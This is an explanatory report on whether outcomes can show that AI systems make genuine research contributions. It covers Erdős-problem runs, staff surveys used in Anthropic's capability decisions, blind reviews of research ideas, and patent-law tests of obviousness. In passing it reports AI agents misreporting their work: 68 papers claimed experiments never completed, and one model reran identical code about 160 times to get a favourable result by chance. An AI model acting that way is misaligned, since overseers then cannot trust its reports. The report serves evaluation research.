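# Can outcomes show that AI systems make genuine research contributions?

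## What is a genuine research contribution, and which outcomes could reveal one?

A research contribution is a result that adds to what a field knows, such as a theorem, a measurement or a drug that works. Machines have had some claim to making such contributions since the 2000s, when a laboratory robot named Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them experimentally. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026), who helped build Adam, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, have since made such claims common, especially in mathematics. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 statement about when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. A language model had helped find the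 counterexample. A computer can check it in seconds, as Porto (2026) recounts in *Beyond Correctness*, and within hours other people had verified it in two proof-checking programs, against a version of the conjecture fixed beforehand.

Few announcements are that easy to judge. Usually there is no famous conjecture to compare the result with and no short calculation that would check it, but someone still has to decide whether the AI system has discovered anything.

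### Four claims in one sentence

"The AI made a discovery" contains four claims: the result is correct; it is new, meaning that nobody had it before; it is significant, meaning that researchers in the field have some reason to care; and it is the system's own work, rather than that of the people who ran the system or of an earlier author whose text the system absorbed. A result is a genuine contribution if all four claims are true. This standard is demanding. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, and the four were independent, the chance that all were true would be 41%.

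Researchers who evaluate AI systems make similar distinctions. King separates nine questions about a machine scientist and wants different evidence for each: a proof or an independent experiment for correctness, a thorough search of earlier work for novelty, a full log of human interventions for autonomy. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, uses the term "authority borrowing" for the usual mistake of presenting strength on one count as if it implied strength on the rest.

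A run that Google DeepMind carried out in December 2025 shows that a correct answer to a problem listed as open may not address the intended question, be new, or be substantial enough for a paper. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team gave its research agent, Aletheia, 700 questions listed as open in a public database of problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent's own checking step passed 212 answers. Human graders could reach a verdict on 200 of them, and found 137 wrong and 63 correct. Of the correct answers, 50 addressed a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. Eight of the remaining 13 already had solutions in the literature. The other five looked new, but the team's experts judged that none would make a research paper by itself. A later paper from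 the same group, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reclassified one of the five as a known result.

Software can now check the first claim, at least in mathematics. A formal proof is written so that a program such as Lean can verify every step. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) says the correctness of such a proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. But the software checks only the statement it is given. Porto points out that a Lean file can compile without errors yet state the wrong theorem, or one that mathematicians have known for years. Aletheia correctly solved Erdős problem 75, a non-trivial question, as Erdős had printed it, but outside experts then told the team that his wording was wrong.

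Checking novelty turned out to be the slow part. A rediscovery is a correct result that somebody had already found, and the Erdős run produced several. One was a variant of a problem from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Another had its answer in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have noticed that they had settled a question of Erdős. Contamination means that a solution, or much of one, was in the material the model was trained on or given. It often accompanies rediscovery, but a model can also rediscover a result without having been exposed to it, as people do. Feng and colleagues found no signs of copying in the agent's reasoning logs, but the logs cannot rule out that the model reproduced something from its training data, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

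Credit can also belong to the people who worked with the AI. In one of the DeepMind projects, Aletheia supplied an outline and the crucial ideas, and two mathematicians worked out the proofs, finding simpler routes of their own for some of them. Feng and colleagues grade this as collaboration on a three-step scale of autonomy, which they keep separate from a five-step scale of significance. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) notes that a sceptic can treat every joint discovery as one that humans made with AI as a tool.

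People usually judge significance, and much of the rest, by asking someone who knows the field. An expert impression is a specialist's judgement of a result or a system, made without a fixed external test. Examples include the staff surveys that some developers use in capability decisions. Feng and colleagues insist that only mathematicians expert in the particular area can assess a result's significance, and that there may be only a handful of such people in the world for a given problem. Experts also do not always agree. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) reports that annotators often differ about what counts as novel when they judge a whole research proposal, and recommends judging each claim within it separately.

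### Three outcomes that leave a record

The alternative is to look at what happened before and after the result appeared. An outcome-based indicator is an observable fact about a result's history or reception that is evidence of a genuine contribution. Courts have weighed such facts in patent cases for decades and call them secondary considerations.

Three kinds of outcome evidence are available for AI results. *Earlier failed attempts* are documented, competent efforts by other people that did not reach the result. An *open problem* is a publicly stated question with no solution known to the people who keep the record of it. *Independent uptake* is the use of a result by people with no stake in its success. Each kind is more relevant to some of the four claims than to others.

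| Indicator | Correct? | New? | Significant? | The system's own work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier failed attempts | No | Yes, if the people who failed knew the literature | Partly: somebody thought it worth the effort | Evidence against copying; none about human help |
| Open problem | Only in that the question was fixed beforehand | Yes, as far as the record is complete | Weakly: somebody thought it worth stating | Evidence against copying; none about human help |
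| Independent uptake | Partly: users run into errors | No, since old results are useful too | Yes | No |

Failed attempts by good people count slightly against the correctness of a claimed solution, which is more likely to contain a mistake than a claimed solution to an easy exercise. Tao remarks that any mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of purported proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. A problem can also be open without anyone having tried and failed to solve it. Feng and colleagues concluded that the questions they settled had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

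Uptake is useful because it depends on other researchers. Tao describes how other mathematicians digest and accept a proof, which eventually reaches textbooks, and says that authors and their tools cannot optimise this process by themselves. However, uptake is slow, which is a drawback for anyone who has to make a decision this year.

The last column is the weak one. Training data cannot contain the full solution to a problem that nobody had solved, so the first two indicators help to exclude one kind of borrowing. They cannot distinguish a system that worked alone from one whose users gave it the decisive idea. That requires a record of who chose the problem, who supplied the key hypothesis and who repaired the failures, which is roughly what King asks developers to keep.

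### How much an indicator is worth

An indicator is good evidence to the extent that genuine contributions show it more often than other results do. Probability theory makes this exact. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Then:

**odds after seeing the indicator = odds before × (chance of the indicator if the contribution is genuine ÷ chance of the indicator if it is not)**

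This is a form of Bayes' theorem, and the fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, likelihood ratios carry the full import of the evidence. How impressive an indicator sounds therefore doesn't affect its weight as evidence.

In an invented example, developers announce 100 AI results, of which 20 are genuine, so the prior odds that a result is genuine are 1 to 4. The indicator is whether a result answers a question on a list of open problems, and 12 of the 20 genuine results do (60%). In one field, the list's maintainers search the literature thoroughly and fix ambiguous wording before they post a question, so only 4 of the 80 other results answer a listed question (5%). The ratio of 60 to 5 is 12, and multiplying the prior odds by 12 gives 3 to 1. Of the 16 results that have the indicator, 12 are genuine.

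In a neighbouring field, the list is full of forgotten and badly worded questions, and people run models on all of them. Here 36 of the 80 others (45%) also have the indicator, including old theorems, trick readings and plain errors. The ratio drops to 1.33, and the odds that a result with the indicator is genuine are 1 to 3. Learning that an announced result solved a listed open problem therefore raises the chance that it is genuine from 20% to 25%. The genuine results are the same in both fields, so the difference comes entirely from the others.

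An announced success is hard to judge without the attempt count, which is the number of problems and tries behind it, including failures. Suppose a single try has a 1% chance of producing a false result good enough to announce. Over 200 independent tries, the chance of at least one such result is 87%. A reader who sees only the announcement cannot tell whether it followed one try or 200. Tao complains that much of the public evidence on AI in mathematics omits the attempt count, along with the computing cost, the human help and the degree of contamination.

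*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied the same arithmetic to medicine earlier. It considers a team testing 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia, where perhaps ten have one. The study detects 60% of the real links and gives a false positive for 5% of the variants without one. A positive finding therefore makes a link 12 times as probable as before, but the probability is still only about 12 in 10,000. If biased analysis and reporting turn a tenth of the would-be null results into positive findings, a finding makes a link only 4.4 times as probable. When ten teams study the same question, a positive finding from one of them is even weaker evidence.

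An AI result can fail to be genuine because it is wrong, old, trivial or somebody else's, and an indicator can be strong evidence against one of these failures and useless against another. Lean accepts hardly any wrong proofs of correctly stated theorems, so a formal proof is overwhelming evidence against error. But it accepts known theorems as easily as new ones, so the proof's likelihood ratio against rediscovery is about 1. Likelihood ratios from separate indicators can be multiplied only if the indicators are independent. King warns that ten papers analysing one dataset are not ten confirmations. Similarly, a problem's place on a list and a report that earlier attempts failed may both come from one person's brief search.

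This scheme still needs expert impressions, because somebody has to supply the starting odds and estimate the two chances, but they matter less when the indicator is strong. Suppose two specialists start at 10% and 50%. A ratio of 12 moves them to 57% and 92%, so both now think the result is more likely genuine than not. After a ratio of 1.33, they would be at 13% and 57%, about as far apart as when they started.

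### Judging a result and judging a system

Whether a result is a contribution is a separate question from whether the system that produced it can do research, though people often confuse the two. The Jacobian counterexample refutes its conjecture however many other problems the model failed on, but those failures are most of the evidence about the model's research ability.

Feng and colleagues warn readers not to infer from their own results that AI can consistently solve research-level questions. They say that several of their papers grew out of lucky outcomes in a wider testing effort, in which the AI made no autonomous progress on most problems. On the Erdős questions, 13 of the 200 graded answers, or 6.5%, were meaningful. That figure comes from a model of November 2025 and is long out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still the right kind of number because it is a rate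 that includes the failures.

A proof can also be evidence of an AI system's ability even if its result is not new. In First Proof, mathematicians set research problems that they have solved but whose solutions they have kept offline. Aletheia solved one that a 2023 book had listed as open. Three mathematicians had already solved it but not yet published their proof, and Feng and colleagues write that Aletheia's solution would otherwise have merited publication. The answer to the problem was therefore not new, though the argument differed enough for a paper of its own. The earlier proof barely weakens Aletheia's as evidence of ability, because the model could hardly have had access to it. However, Aletheia attempted the problem twice, with different underlying models, and the other attempt produced a critically flawed proof.

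A claim about a system needs evidence from repeated tries, which an indicator attached to a single success can't provide, however strong it is. King holds that one striking demonstration is not enough and that the system should be able to repeat the achievement on more than one problem. He thinks the strongest test fixes the question, the available information and the human contributions before anyone knows the result. *AutoResearch AI* adds that the results should be stable when the same work is run again with a different random seed or different tools.

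Developers need to know whether a system can do research, because a model that can may also be able to speed up the development of its successors, which affects what safeguards it needs before release. They waste effort if they mistake a lucky result for an ability, and could leave the safeguards too weak if they dismiss an ability as luck. A funder who pays for a finished result only needs to know whether that result is a genuine contribution, but one who buys a system for next year's work needs to know how often it succeeds and how much work it takes to check its failures. Regulators also have to rely on evidence that comes mostly from people who benefit from it. Feng and colleagues observe that AI's proponents have obvious reasons to exaggerate, and that mathematicians now have a reason to overstate AI's share in their own work, since doing so brings publicity. Outcomes that outsiders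 can check are attractive for that reason, but a count of solved problems is exposed to two problems Tao warns about: generative AI is unusually apt to satisfy a measure without delivering what the measure stands for, and the industry's financial incentives reward achievements that can be benchmarked.

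## How reliable are expert impressions of AI research?

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic's safety policy would then have required the company to show that it had identified the main risks from such a model and reduced them to an acceptable level. Automated tests no longer helped, because the model passed most of them. Anthropic based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks.

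### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work as an agent). Eleven respondents thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. It had some reason to, since several of them had also given inconsistent answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that the five either had judged the model against a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and it gave the final result as none out of 16.

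METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument that Anthropic based on this survey in its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) judged the evidence inadequate to establish that conclusion. One fault was a miscount, because one of the five never answered the question directly. The accurate result is that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer.

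The answer options were a bigger problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would choose the same option. A larger sample would not have shown which of the two was typical. METR wants future surveys to offer an option below 1% or let people write any percentage.

METR also thought that the wording could push answers downward. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was a main input for ruling the higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Contacting only the people whose answers implied high risk could only lower the number of worried respondents, because any of the other eleven who had misread the question in the opposite direction would have kept their answers. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and found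 no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

Choosing whom to ask is also hard. Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on heavy users, who know a model well but may have work that is unusually easy to automate. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, some of whom may have had less experience with the model. Respondents' estimates of their own productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must come from real differences between jobs, but nobody can tell how much.

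METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of any credible report, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. The second piece of evidence concerns outcomes, and Anthropic could not have had it before release. METR's review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not do so and asked for no redactions.

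### What happened to the early claims about Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but it didn't do so this time. The initial answers were about the same in both surveys, with five of 16 people in the earlier one and at most five of 18 in this one, although Anthropic found that the newer model's gains were above the previous trend. The samples are small and the respondents may differ, but the question seems to be a poor measure of ability, since it got similar answers about two quite different models.

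Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview fell short mainly because of daily experience using it. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of such decisions, made a qualitative judgement based on talking with employees and watching their work. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement, so it published examples of the model's failures. In one, the model finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code to get a favourable measurement by chance.

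The same system card reports that, in the first weeks of internal use, staff made several specific claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than people first thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified, rather than making an autonomous discovery. In other cases, it was less clear who deserved the credit once Anthropic reconstructed the full timeline.

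Of the four claims that make up a genuine contribution, the early enthusiasts were wrong about significance and about whose work it was. Anthropic does not report that the results were incorrect. It gives no count of the early claims and describes none of them in detail, so outsiders cannot judge how much each one was revised down. It also notes that it followed up only positive claims. If first impressions contain random error, the most enthusiastic ones will tend to be too high, and a second look will lower them even if staff underrate the model's other work just as often. Hindsight bias could add to the effect, since a contribution may look smaller once everyone understands it.

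Anthropic also used impressions to explain why Mythos Preview was better than the trend predicted. It interviewed the people behind the advances, who said that earlier models had given them no significant help. Anthropic calls these interviews its most direct evidence on the question and the evidence it can least substantiate in public.

### A fourfold gain in productivity

Staff also estimated how many times more productive they were with Mythos Preview than they would be with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about four. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research objects that Anthropic published neither the question nor any details of the survey, and left unclear how far it believed the number. The essay shows how much the meaning of the number depends on the missing definition of productivity.

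Redwood's preferred measure is how many times faster everybody at the company would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. Another possible measure is how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI. That gives a higher figure if people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Redwood guesses, with low confidence, that the figure by the first measure is about 1.55. It thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also say something closer to 1.5 than to 4.

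The difference matters because Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Redwood uses a rough model:

**speed of algorithmic research = (speed of labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45**

In Redwood's model, a fourfold speed-up of labour makes algorithmic research about 2.15 times as fast if computing power stays fixed. Redwood assumes that algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast, not far below the threshold of a doubling. Redwood's own guess is that labour is sped up 1.55 times, which would make overall progress less than 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic wrote that a doubling would need a labour speed-up of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it had observed, but in Redwood's model a speed-up of about 5.3 times would be enough. Redwood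 says that the model's exponents are uncertain and that other plausible values would change the results greatly.

Redwood still thinks a careful survey of employees who understand the definitions is one of the best sources available on a model that the public can't use. It would prefer that a third party run the survey.

Anthropic's later decisions still involve such judgements. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 well below its human engineers and reported that METR's testing was consistent with this. It found Claude Opus 5 "not close to substituting" for its researchers. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on the model's shortcomings relative to human researchers, measures of research acceleration and external testing, but none of its section headings mentions a staff survey.

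### Research ideas before and after somebody tries them

The surveys cannot show how often experts are wrong, because nobody knows the right answers, but some experiments can. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 researchers in natural language processing and a language model write proposals on the same topics. Seventy-nine researchers then rated the proposals without knowing where they came from. On average, they gave the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84.

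In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers either an AI's idea or a human's. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper, which other experts then reviewed blind. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, summarise the finding by saying that the apparent novelty of the AI's ideas largely disappeared on execution. The first raters were experts and didn't know the source of each idea, so neither ignorance of the field nor a bias for or against AI explains the change. They had only proposals to judge, which lack information that a finished project contains.

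For *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and asked them to look actively for plagiarism. The experts found that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed substantially from it, and Gupta and Pruthi checked these cases with the original papers' authors. This is a much better test of whether a result is new than asking experts how novel an idea seems, because experts who are told that a document may be a copy search for the original instead of comparing the idea with whatever comes to mind.

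People also misjudge the effect of AI on their own work. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned 246 tasks from 16 experienced open-source programmers to be done with or without AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. In February 2026, METR estimated that returning participants now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The 2025 slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of AI tools. But the programmers' estimates afterwards were off by 39 percentage points, which is still a reason to distrust self-reports, and METR cites its experience with such trials as a reason for doubting the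 Opus 4.6 survey.

### Reviewers who disagree

Experts often disagree about the quality of the same research, so their impressions are an imperfect measure of it. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other.

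The two figures, a quarter of all papers and half of the accepted ones, describe the same disagreement. Suppose that each committee accepts 25 of 100 papers and that they disagree on 25. About 12 or 13 of those are papers that only the first committee accepted, which is half of its 25. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on about 37 or 38. The reviewers therefore did better than chance, but one acceptance is modest evidence that a paper is good.

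Agreement was even lower in the first study by Si and colleagues. They measured how well half of the reviewers could predict which ideas the other half would place near the top or bottom. The accuracy was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The reviewers saw only proposals, which probably made the task harder.

AI developers have nonetheless offered conference acceptances as evidence that their systems can do research. Kirgis and colleagues object that papers are easy to generate and that developers need not disclose how many attempts they made. The AI Scientist-v2 team did disclose its count. It submitted three manuscripts to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold.

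### Authors who grade an AI's version of their own paper

Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who knew the research question well, so they used what they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. These graders have spent months on the same problem, and the agent cannot have read their findings.

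Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when data have changed in ways that make a model unreliable. They had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, and further computing power for experiments. The authors scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, with confidence of 4 and 5 out of 5. They found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents dropped these after small, weak experiments and then defended narrow negative results. One author called it a "huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

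The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, already had a preferred approach to the question, and were co-authors of the evaluation. Some of its lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI research will soon become self-accelerating. However, several of the defects are not matters of taste. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text, while the human authors' paper had 15. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol on different scaffolding produced nearly all the same failures. Still, the evaluation covered only two research questions and used models from mid-2026.

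Twelve of the co-authors predicted the results before anyone saw them. Their median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30%, and ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. Their predictions about the engineering were much worse. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents solved every technical problem except one bug in the scaffolding. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick results, but according to the logs, the agents dropped attractive claims that their data did not support. These experts were roughly right about the verdict but wrong about much of what the agents could do. Even afterwards, they disagreed about the cause of the failure. Some blamed a lack of creativity, and others an inability to let go of a first idea.

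### What a checklist leaves to experts

*Into the Unknown* goes furthest in replacing the expert with fixed criteria. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions each would have to meet to succeed. Lee and colleagues turned these conditions into rubrics (detailed lists of questions) and had an AI judge apply them to 135 papers by nine agents. No paper met all the conditions, 114 failed the integrity checks, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed.

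Lee and colleagues then tested the rubrics against the scientists' judgments. Each scientist read three of the AI papers without knowing which agent had written them and answered three questions about each. Lee and colleagues split the answers into individual criticisms, then counted how many the rubrics addressed and, of those, how many matched the AI judge's assessment.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Addressed by the rubric | AI judge agreed |
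|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What major weaknesses would you raise as a reviewer? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the quality or impact of your own paper? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The rubrics captured everything about whether a paper did what the scientist had asked, but the AI judge reproduced fewer than half of the criticisms about quality and impact. In one case, the judge gave a paper high marks for engaging with earlier work because the paper compared its method with many others. The scientist agreed that the paper made these comparisons, but objected that they did not explain why the new method was designed as it was. Lee and colleagues conclude that rubrics can check necessary conditions, but that experts are still needed to judge scientific merit.

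These figures measure only how many faults a rubric catches. The agents did not produce an excellent paper, so the figures cannot show whether a rubric would identify one. The AI judge is also not fully consistent. When it graded the same 52 papers four times, it gave 86.5% of them the same overall grade every time. For a second AI judge, the figure was 57.7%.

### Quick impressions and structured review

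An expert impression can mean anything from a ticked box to weeks of work. The better procedures have experts set their criteria before they see the result. The scientists in *Into the Unknown* wrote down their conditions in advance, which prevents the confusion over thresholds that Anthropic found among its five respondents. External testers of Claude Mythos Preview did something similar with an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of them and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Readers can interpret this comparison without relying on anyone's general impression of the model, but the testers warned that the problem was unusually easy to verify.

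Blind review removes a different error, partiality for or against machines, and an adversarial instruction such as Gupta and Pruthi's helps reviewers catch rediscovery. Expertise makes impartiality and blinding harder, because the people who know a question best have usually settled on their own way of answering it and can often tell whose attempt they are reading. An organiser could partly address this by mixing in unlabelled attempts by human researchers from outside the project, but that would be expensive. First Proof's referees at least have a known solution to compare with.

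Thorough review is also slow. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because grading took experts days. Quick impressions are still useful for choosing which results to review thoroughly, and Anthropic used its staff's early claims about Mythos Preview this way. If Anthropic had also examined a random sample of the results that nobody had praised, it could have estimated how many contributions the first impressions missed.

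## What has patent law learned from judging inventions by outcomes?

A patent lets its owner stop other people from making, using or selling an invention, usually for twenty years. In the United States, an invention qualifies only if it is useful, new and non-obvious. Judges, who are rarely specialists, must decide, often years later, whether an invention was a real advance or an obvious step that any competent person would have taken.

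American courts have asked whether an invention took more than ordinary skill since at least 1851, when the Supreme Court rejected a patent on doorknobs made of clay or porcelain instead of wood or metal. The Court reasoned that an ordinary mechanic could have made the change. For the next century, judges asked whether a product showed "invention", a word the Court admitted nobody could usefully define. Congress put the present test into law in 1952.

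### Prior art, ordinary skill and secondary considerations

The leading interpretation of that test is the Supreme Court's *Graham v. John Deere Co.* (1966). Under *Graham*, a judge establishes what the prior art (everything publicly known before the invention) contained, how the claimed invention differs from it, and the ordinary level of skill in the field. The judge then asks whether the invention would have been obvious at the time to a person of ordinary skill, an imagined practitioner who is competent but not brilliant and knows all the relevant prior art.

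An invention can be new and still fail the non-obviousness test because the step beyond earlier work was too small. The test concerns how hard that step was, not how much the result is worth. Under the 1952 law, it also does not matter whether the inventor got there by a flash of genius or by years of patient experiment.

A judge who has established all three facts may still not know whether an invention was obvious. Lemley and Durie (2008) observe that people tend to recognise obviousness on sight but struggle to reduce it to objective criteria. In *Graham*, the Court allowed judges to consider other facts too, such as commercial success, long-felt but unsolved needs, and the failure of others. It called these secondary considerations and wrote that they "may have relevancy", but did not say how much. The list has grown since. In *Secondary Considerations*, Darrow counts at least fifteen,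 including copying, scepticism and unexpected results, and finds no generally accepted source that lists them all.

The Court wanted such evidence partly because it concerns economics and motives, which judges understand better than technology. It cited Justice Felix Frankfurter's remark that the judiciary was "most ill-fitted" for the technical duties patent law gives it. The Court also thought the evidence could stop judges from reading an invention back into earlier work. According to *Fixing Secondary Considerations in Patent Obviousness Analysis* (Liu, 2020), a 1964 article that the Court relied on gave another reason: facts about an invention's reception make courts less dependent on partisan expert witnesses.

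### What knowing the answer does to people's judgement

Hindsight bias is the tendency to find a result obvious, or an event predictable, once one knows about it. To measure it, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some people whether a city should take a precaution against flooding. They told others that a flood had since caused damage, and asked whether the city should have taken the precaution. According to *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the first group thought the city should hire staff for the coming winter, while 56.9% of the second group thought it should have done so. Some people in the second group had received jury instructions meant to remove the bias, but the instructions did not work.

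The law professor Gregory Mandel adapted this design to patents. He took two inventions from real lawsuits: a baseball marked with finger positions, which lets players learn different pitches without a coach, and a plastic fishing lure with salt mixed into it. *Not So Obvious After All* (Lunney and Johnson, 2012) explains that participants read about a page of background on the problem, and that some also learned what the inventor had done. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reports that knowing what the inventor had done distorted participants' decisions more than hindsight distorts other legal judgements. Explicit warnings about hindsight did not help.

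People who knew the invention and called it obvious were also more confident than people who had not seen it, according to 271 Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), a patent lawyer's summary of the research. Deciding as a jury instead of alone made no difference. According to the same summary, judges were as prone to hindsight bias as jurors, and patent examiners did only slightly better, by 0.2 standard deviations.

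Mandel also found that secondary considerations did not correct the bias, which undermines one of the Supreme Court's reasons for using them. Jurors who now find the answer easy may dismiss earlier failures to find it by supposing that those people weren't trying very hard. The failures still have value as evidence, but people who already know the solution may give them too little weight.

The experiments cannot show who was right about the baseball and the lure, because people who have not seen an answer may also overrate the difficulty of finding it. Lunney and Johnson argue that hindsight often improves a judgement. In their view, when a problem turns out to be harder than a researcher expected, a patent system should reward the actual difficulty, which only hindsight reveals. They also point out that courts that warn against hindsight rely on it whenever they consider evidence of sales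 or copying, because both happen after an invention.

They accept that hindsight misleads a judge who uses it to choose which parts of the prior art to look at. One judge pictured the inventor in a workshop with all the earlier references hanging on the walls. If someone takes down every reference except the two the inventor combined, the invention looks trivial.

*Not So Obvious After All* finds a related mistake in *Graham* itself. Graham had patented a clamp that lets a plough ride over buried rocks. In his improved version, the plough's shank sat below a hinge plate instead of above it, and his lawyers argued that this let the shank flex along its whole length. The Court replied that a competent person who was told this flexing was useful would immediately have swapped the two parts. But that person would first have had to realise that flexing was useful, and Lunney and Johnson say nobody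 at the time knew all the reasons the new arrangement worked better. The Court also based its decision on an earlier clamp that had all the same elements and worked in the same way.

Mandel's preferred remedy is to split the trial, so that jurors decide whether an invention was obvious before they learn what it is. 271 Blog (2006) reports that this produces far more accurate decisions than current methods, though "accurate" here must mean close to the judgement of people who never saw the answer. Splitting a trial is awkward, but something similar would be easy for research problems. Specialists could record how hard they think an open question is, and how they would approach it, before they learn that an AI system has answered it.

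### A sprayer that sold well

The Supreme Court decided the case about Graham's plough together with a dispute over a patent owned by Cook Chemical, an insecticide maker. Cook had evidence of all three outcomes that the Court listed. In 1947 it was buying finger-operated pumps from another company, Calmar, and hanging them on the necks of its bottles in cardboard holders. Workers had to pack the bottles by hand, and pumps often broke or disappeared before they reached a customer. Cook urged Calmar to develop a sprayer that a machine could fit directly to the bottle and that would not leak in transit. Calmar tried several designs, but none was completely successful.

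By 1956 Baxter Scoggin, an officer of Cook, had perfected a sprayer with a screw-on cap that held the pump down and sealed it. It was soon in wide use, and by 1958 Calmar was selling a very similar one. Two lower courts upheld Scoggin's patent. The trial judge reasoned that even a short last step deserves a patent if others could not take it.

The Supreme Court disagreed because of what the patent covered. Scoggin first claimed the whole combination of pump and cap, but the Patent Office rejected all 15 of his claims. He got the patent only by limiting it to two details of the seal: a moulded rib instead of a gasket, and a small gap between his cap and the one on the bottle. A 1953 patent on caps for pouring spouts, which the examiner had not cited, already showed both. The industry had needed and bought a sprayer that did not leak, so the need and the sales were evidence about the whole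 device but provided little evidence about the two details the patent covered.

The Court dismissed Calmar's failures too. Attempts before 1953 were irrelevant because the pouring-spout patent had not yet appeared. Nobody used the patent afterwards either, but the Court thought this didn't matter because an ordinary patent search would have found it. The law assumes that a person of ordinary skill knows all the relevant prior art, whereas a real pump designer might well not think of looking under pouring spouts. That several designers failed to look there is some evidence that the connection was not obvious to people like them.

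### A battery that experts doubted

The Supreme Court ruled for an inventor the same day in *U.S. v. Adams* (1966). Adams had experimented at home for years and built a battery with one electrode of magnesium and another of cuprous chloride, a copper compound. It could be stored dry indefinitely and started working within half an hour after someone added water. It then gave a nearly constant voltage at temperatures from −65°F to 200°F.

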